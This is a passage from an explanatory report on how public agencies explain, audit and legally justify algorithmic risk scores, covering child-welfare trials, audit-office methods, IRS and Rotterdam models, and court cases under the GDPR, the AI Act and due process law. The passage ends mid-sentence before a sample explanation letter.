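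Giving staff so little information also had a drawback. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research in which Allegheny screeners considered the tool unreliable and together made a game of working out how it behaved.

Staff judgement also affected racial disparities. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that decisions by staff using the tool had smaller disparities than the tool's scores alone would have produced. One worker considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant to a family's present situation. Evidence is mixed on whether the tool reduced disparities compared with having no tool. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change, while a paper by Rittenhouse and co-authors, accepted for publication in May 2026, found smaller gaps between Black and White children in investigations and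 removals.

### Field trials in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best recent evidence, from a randomised trial in a Colorado county with a similar tool. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, teams of about five social workers could see a risk score when deciding whether to investigate. The teams knew what the tool predicted and which kinds of records it used, but they received no explanation of individual scores.

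Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six hospital outcomes, including injuries, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which narrowly meets the threshold (p = 0.046).

The teams investigated about as many children as before, and no more of those with high scores, so the benefits did not come from following the scores. Their notes more often mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation, which was not an input to the model. The benefits came mainly in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

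In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where officials randomly gave some teams access to the scores. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but discounted middling ones and those they disagreed with. They often argued that the model gave too much weight to the past and had no information about the context. Only two decisions changed in response to a high score.

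The two studies are compatible, because a score can change what a team discusses without anyone treating it as a reason to investigate. The Douglas County recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when workers were still getting used to it. Both trials compared a score with no score. They strengthen the case for giving experienced staff a well-designed score, but they do not test whether an explanation would add anything.

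### Why explanations may not help

The warning about unusual flats provides the most direct experimental support for information overload. Overload was also a practical problem for the Colorado screeners in the *Sibyl* study, who spent five to ten minutes on each case and only the last minute or two on the decision. The first version of Sibyl showed them more than 400 factors. They asked for fewer, so the researchers cut the default list to ten.

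A plausible explanation may also make a wrong score easier to accept. Suppose a claimant's file contains someone else's change of address. If the caseworker sees only a score of 80, she has to open the file to find out why. If the screen also shows "irregular income and a recent change of address", the score seems reasonable and she may not check whether the claimant moved. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations led people to trust a biased model. In their own study, however, explanations raised analysts' confidence without reducing escalations, so greater confidence does not always change what people do.

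Explanations of a model's inputs also cannot cover facts the model lacks. In the Colorado trial, a list of the ten largest contributions would not have mentioned the new allegation, which was often the most important fact. Staff had practised with examples of this problem before the trial. A first report of sexual abuse required an investigation however low the score, while a long family history did not justify one if the new allegation fell short of the legal definition of abuse. Teaching staff what a score leaves out may be more useful than explaining each score and is much cheaper, but the trial did not test the training separately.

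### What a fair test would require

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments understate the benefits. People paid a small amount to price flats have little reason to study a formula. The fraud analysts saw only cases the model was unsure about, had little time to get used to each method, and received no feedback on their decisions. They said they wanted explanations they could check against the transaction and a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been. The experiments also used feature lists and formulas, and other types of explanation might work better.

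This is a good reason to run better trials, but unrealistic experiments can also overstate the benefits, as the first fraud study probably did. A fair trial would randomly assign caseworkers or teams to one of four conditions: the file alone, the file with a score, the file with a score and an explanation, or the file with a score and a fake explanation. Comparing the second and third conditions would show what the explanation adds. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether its content matters or whether any extra text makes people more careful. Caseworkers would need training and feedback beforehand, and would then handle the usual mix of cases under the usual time limits. The main outcome should be something the agency cares about, such as wrongly reduced awards or injuries to children, rather than agreement with the model.

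An agency cannot deliberately show staff wrong scores for families currently at risk, so it needs a separate test of whether staff detect errors. It could give them closed cases with known outcomes and alter some of the scores or records, much as the Allegheny fault did by accident. It could also ask half of the caseworkers to record their own view before seeing the score, to test whether this remedy, which seemed to work for flat prices, also works in casework.

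Such a test would have to be large. Suppose caseworkers catch 50% of wrong scores without explanations, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. It would need nearly 400 wrong scores in each group. If one score in ten is wrong, as it might be in ordinary casework, that means almost 4,000 files per group, and more if each caseworker reviews many of them. Adding wrong scores would reduce the number of files needed, but staff might notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

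## How auditors test a model they cannot read

A public auditor normally checks a decision against a stated criterion, using the evidence behind the decision. Suppose a regulation ends a benefit award when the claimant's savings exceed £16,000. The auditor draws a sample of stopped awards, finds the bank statement for each one, and checks whether the balance is above the limit. If a statement shows £12,000, the decision was wrong, regardless of the caseworker's reasoning.

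Most of this procedure still works when a learned model selects a claim for review. In the running example, an auditor can check whether the claimant had an irregular income (A) and a recent change of address (B), then rerun the model and confirm the score of 80. This confirms that the agency applied its rule. But the auditor has no criterion to compare the rule with, because the points the model adds for each fact came from training and appear in no regulation or manual.

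Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) says auditors are used to traditional algorithms, whose basis is usually transparent, but many machine learning models arrive at rules that are hard to understand or question. Auditors can still test the system as a whole without a reason for each score, using criteria such as the share of reviews that should find an error or the largest acceptable gap in wrong flags between two groups. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes auditability from explainability. It defines auditability to include "reviewability", which depends on good documentation and access to system logs.

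### The five audit offices' guide

In 2020 the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint guide to auditing machine learning, which they updated in 2023. According to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a short description of the guide by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, it contains a catalogue of risks and suggested tests and comes with a tool for building questionnaires.

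Much of the work needs no specialist. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom's summary of the guide, compares it to auditing any other project. Auditors can ask whether the agency had a clear goal and whether it can maintain the model after the consultants leave. Such questions matter because, according to the five offices, developers often focus on one numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness or legal compliance, and the officials who own the model may not tell the developers what they need. Agencies that rely on outside suppliers may also take on a model without knowing how to maintain it.

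The Norwegian audit office, Riksrevisjonen, has combined the guide with a Dutch framework in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, a list of questions to ask agencies. The table groups the main tests.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Records of the model's purpose, design choices, owners and monitoring | Whether the agency set criteria and made someone responsible for meeting them |
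| Data | Sources, selection rules and a sample of records | Whether the training cases resemble the cases the model now scores |
| Performance | Scores and outcomes for cases left out of training | How often the model is right about new cases |
| Comparison | Results of older or simpler methods on the same cases | Whether the model improves on the alternatives |
| Fairness | Scores, outcomes and group membership | Whether one group suffers more errors |
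| Reproducibility | Code, software versions, settings and training data | Whether the documented procedure produces the model in use |
| Explainability | The model, its documentation and staff who know it | Whether the agency can describe how inputs affect results, and weighed readability against performance |

Only the last of these tests requires an explanation of the model. In the performance test, for example, an auditor can match case numbers to find any overlap between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. Beckstrom warns that when developers test a model on the data they used to build it, its performance looks better than it is. An agency might report 95% accuracy for a model that reaches only 70% on new cases.

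To test reproducibility fully, an auditor retrains the model from the archived data and settings and checks whether the result matches the original. A test that takes less work is to rescore a sample of old cases from the original records and compare the results with the scores that staff saw. This comparison should have revealed the faulty database queries that returned false zeros in Allegheny County. A perfect match shows only that the agency followed its procedure, which may itself contain mistakes.

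Riksrevisjonen rates each answer low, medium or high, counts these as 0, 0.5 and 1, and reports an average for each ethical principle. The average can hide a serious failure. One of the six questions on equal treatment is whether the data and model lead to discrimination. A purchased system rated low on that question and high on the other five would score 83%. Riksrevisjonen calls the result an "activity level", a fair name because it measures how much of the recommended work an agency has done.

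### Testing with queries

An auditor can also submit real, altered or invented records to the model and see what scores come back. Four such queries describe the running example's learned model completely: 10 for neither fact, 30 for A alone, 20 for B alone and 80 for both. They also give the size of the interaction:

80 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 40

For the scorecard, the same sum is 80 − 50 − 40 + 10 = 0, because its points simply add up. The auditor learns this without seeing either formula. The auditor cannot use the queries to distinguish the learned model from the network whose internal unit was active for "neither", but this affects no claimant because the two give everyone the same score.

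A model with 400 yes/no inputs can receive 2^400 different records, or about 2.6 × 10^120, which is too many for any computer to test. An auditor can feasibly test small changes to one claimant's record. Changing each input in turn takes 400 queries, and changing every pair takes another 79,800. The results show how the model treats records close to that claimant's and may not hold for the next claimant.

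Auditors have to sample to reach conclusions about claimants in general. If an auditor changes the nationality field on 3,000 randomly chosen claims and no decision changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the same change would affect fewer than about 1 claim in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the sample size). The sample may still miss rare types of claimant. If 1 claim in 10,000 comes from someone with a particular residence permit, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains none, so an auditor concerned about that group should sample it separately.

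Riksrevisjonen describes a version of this test in which the auditor changes only a person's sex. The main difficulty is that sex is correlated with other facts, such as vocational education. If the auditor leaves those facts unchanged, the altered record may describe an unusual person, but if the auditor changes them too, it is unclear which change moved the score. Auditors can use SHAP charts to choose which fields to test first, but they still have to query the model, because the share of a score that SHAP assigns to a field does not reliably show how the score would respond if that field changed.

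### Finding unequal errors without an explanation

Querying a model can miss a disparity that is obvious from results. In an invented example, the agency fully checks 2,000 claims, whatever their scores. It randomly chooses 1,000 from claimants born in the country and 1,000 from claimants born abroad. For each claim, the auditor learns the claimant's group, whether the model flagged the claim, and whether the check found an error.

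| Result | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Error, flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Error, not flagged | 30 | 30 |
| No error, flagged | 70 | 180 |
| No error, not flagged | 830 | 720 |

The model finds 70% of the errors in both groups. But among people whose claims were correct, it flags 70 of 900 (7.8%) in the first group and 180 of 900 (20%) in the second. This gap is about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 15), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

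Suppose the model is the one in the running example, which flags a claim only when the claimant has both an irregular income and a recent change of address. Country of birth is not an input, so changing it could not alter a score. The gap exists because, among people with correct claims, those born abroad more often meet both conditions. The auditor can measure the gap without knowing this, but the agency would need to know it to reduce the gap. Riksrevisjonen therefore does not accept the omission of a protected characteristic from the inputs as sufficient evidence of fairness.

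The calculation requires checking claims that the model did not flag. If the agency had reviewed only flagged claims, nobody would know about the 30 missed errors in each group, or how many people had correct claims. The auditor could still see that 50% of the flags were right in the first group (70 of 140) and 28% in the second (70 of 250).

An agency should also choose its measure of fairness before anyone calculates the results. Riksrevisjonen notes that it is often impossible to satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and Amsterdam's measures gave conflicting results when the city tested Smart Check.

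### Judging tax models by their results

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses learned models to help choose which tax returns to examine. Its watchdog is the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) covers two models for individual returns, one for companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million, and one for large partnerships.

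The company model uses the other lines of a return to estimate what each line should contain, and scores the differences. One of the individual models works much the same way. The IRS trained the models on current returns, without using the results of past examinations. An unusual return can be correct, so a high score is not evidence of underpaid tax until someone examines the return.

The IRS's usual measure of success is the no-change rate, the share of examinations that leave the tax bill unchanged. An earlier TIGTA audit found a rate of nearly 50% for company returns chosen by an older method. A low rate means that fewer compliant taxpayers are examined, but it is a poor measure of how much money the examinations bring in.

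The two aims conflicted in a pilot of a new model for selecting individual returns to examine. The model brought in more tax per hour of examination, but more of the examinations ended with no change. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each method selects 100 returns that take 10 hours each to examine. The old method finds underpaid tax on 70 of them, averaging $5,000, or $350 an hour. The new one finds it on 60, averaging $8,000, or $480 an hour. An auditor can establish both results, but whether the extra revenue justifies ten more examinations that end with no change depends on what the agency is supposed to achieve. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

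Auditors had no results to judge for two models the IRS was already using. The IRS had tested the company model on past examination results, without a randomised trial, before deploying it in March 2021. The division responsible had no specific data on the examinations that followed. The IRS had also begun examining 82 returns identified by the partnership model, from partnerships with average assets of more than $10 billion, but none of those examinations had closed. TIGTA concluded that the IRS could not readily show whether its models were improving examinations overall.

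TIGTA suggested several ways to use results the IRS already collects. One of the models for individual returns flags for examiners the three issues on each return that look most suspicious, and examiners can drop any of them or add their own. If a flagged issue rarely leads to more tax, the IRS could stop flagging it. If examiners keep finding underpaid tax on an issue that the model does not flag, they have found a gap in the model without reading it.

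TIGTA also recommended that the IRS combine several algorithms where appropriate to improve accuracy, and the IRS replied that it already did. Combining algorithms usually makes a model harder to read. An auditor who judges a model by its results can reasonably recommend this, but it may leave a taxpayer less able to find out why the IRS chose her return.

### Missing records at the IRS

Undocumented tests are of little use to an auditor. In September 2026, TIGTA published *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which examined documentation for high-impact uses of AI at the IRS. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that one of five cases had documents describing its testing procedures and the other four had no testing documentation. Managers said that they had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting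 or standardising the checks.

Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the agency. A missing document also does not prove that a test never took place or that the model failed it. But without the document, outsiders cannot confirm the result, and later IRS staff cannot repeat the test to see whether anything has changed. The IRS agreed to standardise and document its data checks and said it had already done so. It also promised impact assessments for the high-impact uses in operation as of November 2026.

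Auditors also need to know which models exist. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 126 active uses of AI in the IRS's inventory for June 2025. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 of them were missing from public reports because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects. GAO found that the inventory itself left out several tools that officials said they used to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of its entries did not state an expected benefit, which leaves auditors no stated benefit to test those uses against.

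### Dutch audits and the Rotterdam model

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch national audit office, has tested its own framework on algorithms in use. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, describes a first trial on three algorithms, ranging from decision trees to neural networks for facial recognition. The same questions worked for all three. The auditors also learned that an algorithm is usually one of several in a chain, used by different people at different stages, and they recommend mixed teams that can divide the work.

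In 2022 the Court applied the framework to nine algorithms. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over an algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. Auditors can check who can log in to a system without understanding its weights, so an agency can fail such an audit even if its model is simple. Passing is also only limited evidence that a model is fair, because a well-run process can still produce a model that makes unfair mistakes.

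Journalists examined a single model more closely in Rotterdam, where the city had used machine learning to choose welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model file and training data and published their reconstruction in 2023. The model used 315 inputs and hundreds of decision trees, too many to follow by reading, so the reporters ran profiles through it and varied details to see how the scores changed. Being a woman, being a parent and not speaking fluent Dutch could each raise a person's score.

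These experiments are good evidence about the model's behaviour, because the reporters had the model itself rather than just the city's account of it. They are weaker evidence about wrongful investigations, because parents' higher scores might be mistaken or might reflect more errors in their claims. To find out which, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of recipients.

### What each level of access allows

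Rotterdam's reporters could run any test they liked, while those in Amsterdam needed city staff to run theirs. An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on this kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and case results | How often the model is wrong, and for which groups | Why it is wrong, and what a different record would have scored |
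| Queries | How particular changes affect the score for the records tested | What happens to untested combinations, and whether the training data were sound |
| Training data | Whether labels are reliable and groups are well represented | What the model learned from the data |
| Weights and code | What the model computes for any record, and what its developers optimised | Whether its predictions are right, unless there are results to compare |

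Auditors can answer different questions at each level, so more technical access does not make up for missing results. An auditor with the full weights of the IRS's partnership model but no results from completed examinations could not tell whether the model was finding underpaid tax.

An auditor who queries a model through the agency's own system also has to trust that the model being tested is the one in use. With access to logs, the auditor can check this by submitting the records of, say, 500 past cases. If the scores match those that staff saw at the time, it is probably the same model. Auditors with a copy of the model can run as many queries as their hardware allows, without revealing to the agency what they are looking for.

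By inspecting a model's weights, an auditor can sometimes establish what no sample of queries could. If the model is a set of decision trees, software can list every field the trees use. If nationality is not on the list, changing that field alone cannot alter the score for any of the 2^400 possible records. Other fields may still be proxies for nationality, so the auditor would also need to compare error rates across nationalities.

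Code is useful to auditors mainly because it shows what a model's developers intended. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, identified six methods in a survey of algorithm audits, and it recommends code audits for finding out what developers set a machine learning system to optimise. For example, a benefit agency may say its model looks for fraud when the code trains it to predict any overpayment, including those caused by the agency's own mistakes. An auditor who noticed this would have a strong finding before testing any of the model's scores.

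### What Canada's AI register leaves out

Members of the public usually have none of these kinds of access and depend on what agencies publish. Canada released its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in it, from 42 federal organisations. The register's fields include each system's purpose, users, developer, data sources, capabilities and results.

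The entries show that a system exists and whom to ask about it, but many say little about the data. About a quarter (24.4%) do not specify their data practices, and others mention only "internal documents" or files from a shared drive. Administrative data can reflect officials' earlier judgements, as Amsterdam's "investigation worthy" labels did, and a reader cannot check for this without knowing where the data came from.

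The register's entries also vary in how they address mistakes. Some describe a system as a pilot or an experiment, so readers know that its performance is uncertain. Some stress accuracy and reliability, while others mention no risks, limitations or errors, even when the system classifies or summarises documents. Many entries describe results as goals, such as reducing workload or managing backlogs.

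One system for employment insurance identifies cases where a recalculation would not change anything. An auditor would want to know how often it is wrong, because a claimant whose case it wrongly dismissed could miss out on money without learning that a recalculation might have helped. The fields Das and colleagues list do not include an error rate, overall or by group. The register also has little information about how staff work with these systems or what training they receive.

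Das and colleagues studied the register's wording and did not test the systems, so an entry that does not mention testing may still describe a carefully tested model. They also used judgement to sort the entries and did not formally measure agreement between coders. Still, a reader of the register cannot tell a tested system from an untested one. Adding the date and results of the latest test to each entry would fix that, and would take very little work for systems that agencies have already tested.

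## The legal duty to give reasons

In many countries, a claimant whose payments have stopped has a legal right to the reasons for the decision, so she can usually demand more than a reader of a public register can. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, requires the agency to give reasons so that she can understand the decision and decide whether she has grounds to challenge it. A court also needs the reasons to check whether the agency acted lawfully.

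The duty varies by country. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must give a welfare recipient notice of its reasons, and a hearing, before it ends her benefits. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes do. The House of Lords explained in *South Bucks v Porter* (2004) that when a duty exists, the reasons can be brief if they are intelligible and deal with the main points in dispute. South Africa's Promotion of Administrative Justice Act has an unusually strong sanction. If an agency fails to give adequate reasons on request, a court presumes that it had no good reason unless the agency proves otherwise.

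These rules do not require officials to report everything they thought. "Your savings were £18,000 and the limit is £16,000" is an adequate reason for ending an award, whether a hunch or a model's score led the official to open the file, provided the official then checked the savings and applied the rule. The difficulty arises when the score itself determines something, most often whom the agency investigates. Selection for a check usually leaves the award unchanged, so in many legal systems the agency has no duty to give reasons for it.

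### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

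An organisation could try to avoid both articles by having a person sign off on the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this tactic in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her.

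On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because it would not be concise or intelligible. In the full judgment, the Court adds that the complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it.

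A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. Public agencies that buy models should consider these rules before they sign a confidentiality clause.

Both cases concerned private credit scoring, but the GDPR provisions that the Court interpreted also bind public authorities. A benefit agency that lets a score determine a significant decision therefore owes the claimant the same kind of explanation. National legislation can restrict this right to protect important public interests, including taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A separate directive covers police and prosecutors when they deal with crime.

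It is less certain how far the rulings apply to an agency that uses scores to choose claims for review. If staff almost always follow the score, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case applies easily. But the agency could argue that a review has no significant effect on the claimant. That argument is fairly good if the review is a request for one payslip, but poor if it means unannounced home visits or months without money.

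### Article 86 of the AI Act and its date

The EU's AI Act covers decisions that an official makes with a model's help, which the GDPR often does not cover. Under Article 86 of the Act, a person can demand an explanation from a body that based a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must describe the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Déjà vu?* (2025), a comparison of the two laws, concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR's protection.

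*Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Austrian social affairs ministry, points out that Article 86 does not specify what information an organisation must provide. It confirms that systems for assessing entitlement to public benefits count as high-risk. It is less clear whether this category includes a model that only selects existing claims for review. Article 86 also leaves open whether "main elements of the decision" means the official's reasons, the factors behind the model's output, or both. An agency could plausibly answer "the score prompted a review, and the review found undeclared earnings", which would not explain why the claimant scored 80.

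Under the Act, a learned model that ranks claims is an AI system, but the recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A program that stops an award whenever a database shows savings above £16,000 is therefore probably not covered, although its mistakes can do just as much harm.

It is hard to establish when people can start using Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed much of the Act, partly because technical standards were late. It moved the classification rules and duties for high-risk systems of the kind used in public benefits to 2 December 2027. Those rules and duties are in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, whereas Article 86 is in a later chapter that the amendment does not mention. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think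 tank, likewise reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 and that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone kept their original dates.

On a plain reading, Article 86 already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that until then it has no high-risk systems to explain. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in service when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A claimant scored by an older model might therefore be unable to rely on the article with confidence until 2030.

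No court has settled this. A Bulgarian court has referred two cases that raise Article 86 of the AI Act to the Court of Justice. One concerns a telecoms company's automatic calculation of a customer's fees (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). The other concerns software that helped an expert witness prepare a report (EU Law Radar). Smith wrote in May 2026 that neither case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86 (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*). The court in the second case has asked whether anyone can invoke the Act in proceedings that began before it applied.

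### French and Dutch limits on public algorithms

France requires more of its own agencies than the EU rules do. An agency that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must, on request, disclose the data it used, the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to that person. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council approved a bill that allowed more decisions to rest on an algorithm alone, on the condition that the agency can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm worked in their case. An agency therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

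The Council was reviewing a bill rather than a particular system, and it was concerned about both complexity and loss of control. Its ban on self-revising algorithms is narrow. Most models in public use learn from past cases once and then stay fixed until somebody retrains them. If an agency tests and approves each new version, the algorithm is not revising its own rules. The agency would still have to explain the fixed version in detail, which is the harder condition to meet for a model with 400 features. The Council also barred agencies from relying solely on an algorithm whose workings they may not disclose for reasons of secrecy.

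Secrecy was the main obstacle in the Dutch case about SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined data from several public bodies, including tax and benefit records, to find people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation authorising it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

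The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree and denied that it learned from data. The judges could not check this because the state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. The legislation also allowed more advanced methods. It did not require the authorities to tell people that the system had produced a risk report about them, so people could be unaware of a report and unable to ask for an explanation of it, however simple the model was.

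### American cases on teachers and home care

American courts have mostly dealt with algorithms under the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away a benefit or a protected job. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government.

Houston's school district used a "value-added" system, a statistical model fitted to pupils' test results, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. It compared the progress of each teacher's pupils with the progress it predicted for them. The supplier, SAS, treated the equations and code as trade secrets, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores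 for errors. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

The judge reasoned that if a policy depends on a secret algorithm and denies people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy, so he did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. Under the EU court's solution, by contrast, a judge or regulator inspects the secret and decides how much to pass on. The American approach gives an agency a strong reason to avoid suppliers who refuse disclosure, but a teacher who wins still does not learn how the supplier calculated her score.

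Disclosure alone might not have been enough in Houston. The model estimated all the teachers' scores together, so a teacher with the equations but without her colleagues' data could not have recalculated her own score. Correcting one score could also change the others, and the district did not correct individual mistakes afterwards.

Idaho's system was much simpler, a weighted sum in a spreadsheet. The state used it to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Analysts had fitted the weights to past cases, so it was a learned model in the broad sense. When some budgets fell sharply, the notices did not properly explain why, and the state at first withheld the formula as a trade secret.

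In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that the budget tool violated due process. Once the claimants' lawyers and experts saw how the state had built it, they could show that the data were unreliable. The analysts had discarded about two-thirds of the records because of gaps and errors. The formula was easy to follow, which helped to prove that the budgets were arbitrary.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. The state then switched to a fixed set of rules, which used about 60 items from a long questionnaire to place each person in a category with a set number of hours. The rules did not use a learned model to decide individual cases. Some people lost many hours of care a week, and the notices did not tell them which answers caused the cut. A federal judge found the notices inadequate.

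A separate case in the state courts concerned notice to the public. The state had not properly announced that it was replacing nurses' judgement with an algorithm, so people had no fair chance to comment. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method in 2017, and a trial judge struck down the rule the following year. The litigation also revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes incorrectly, affecting hundreds of people. A letter listing the answers behind each result might have exposed those errors much sooner.

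### South Africa's grant checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 (about $23) a month. The eligibility system checks bank accounts and government databases, and rejects applicants who appear to receive more than R624 a month. It does not need a learned model to apply this fixed limit.

*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), a judgment of the High Court in Pretoria, describes how the checks worked after the rules changed in April 2022. If the bank check and the database check disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Applicants could apply only online and could not submit new evidence on appeal. Between March and April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The income limit also fell in April, from R595 to R350, so the checks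 were not the only cause.

The agency typically gave applicants a clear reason for refusal, such as that it had identified an alternative source of income. But Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, points out that any bank deposit could count as income, including a loan or money held for someone else. An applicant who borrowed R700 from a friend for medicine would know why the agency refused the grant and that the reason was false, but could not send the appeal body a note from the friend confirming the loan.

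In January 2025 the High Court found several of the regulations unconstitutional. The judge found the bank and database checks unlawful and the online-only application process irrational, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement by IEJ, one of the organisations that brought the case. *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken, says the ruling also requires the agency to accept new evidence on appeal. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the appeal hearing the organisations cited a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and said 99% of applicants' appeals were rejected. These figures come from one side of the dispute, but an appeal process that cannot consider new evidence would probably reject almost everyone.

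The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the SRD grant, and the department responsible has put its plans for a permanent replacement on hold until the court rules.

### What stood in the way of an explanation

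| Case | Type of system | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Learned model: statistical credit score | Secrecy |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Automated credit score, exact method undisclosed | Secrecy |
| French Constitutional Council | No particular system | Complexity and loss of control |
| SyRI | Data matching with a risk model, which the state called a simple decision tree | Secrecy and lack of notice |
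| Houston teachers | Learned model: statistical estimate from test scores | Secrecy, with some complexity |
| Idaho home care | Learned model: weighted sum in a spreadsheet | Secrecy and poor notice |
| Arkansas home care | Fixed formula | Poor notice |
| South African grant | Database and bank checks | None of the three: the reason was clear, but people could not correct it |

Most of these organisations could have given an adequate explanation using information they or their suppliers already had. The cases are therefore good authority against hiding a formula or sending a vague notice. They are much weaker authority on an agency that discloses everything about a model nobody can understand. The French Council considered that problem only in the abstract, and the EU court's statement that complexity is no excuse came in a case about a company that had withheld its method.

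The cases also give some support to officials who think the debate about black boxes is exaggerated. In Arkansas and South Africa, a caseworker with authority to correct the result would have helped people more than any new method of explanation. But the cases don't show that complexity is unimportant. Lawyers can challenge a spreadsheet formula because they can read it, so the judgments may concern simple systems partly because those cases are the easiest to bring.

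### A sample letter

The running example can show what the EU court's standard requires in practice. Suppose the agency is in an EU country and automatically pauses payments for every claim that scores 60 or more, before any official looks at the file. That is a decision without human involvement, and it has a serious effect. The claimant has the earnings record discussed earlier, with one month blank. The software leaves out the blank month, so her pay counts as irregular. She also moved house in May. The agency might write:

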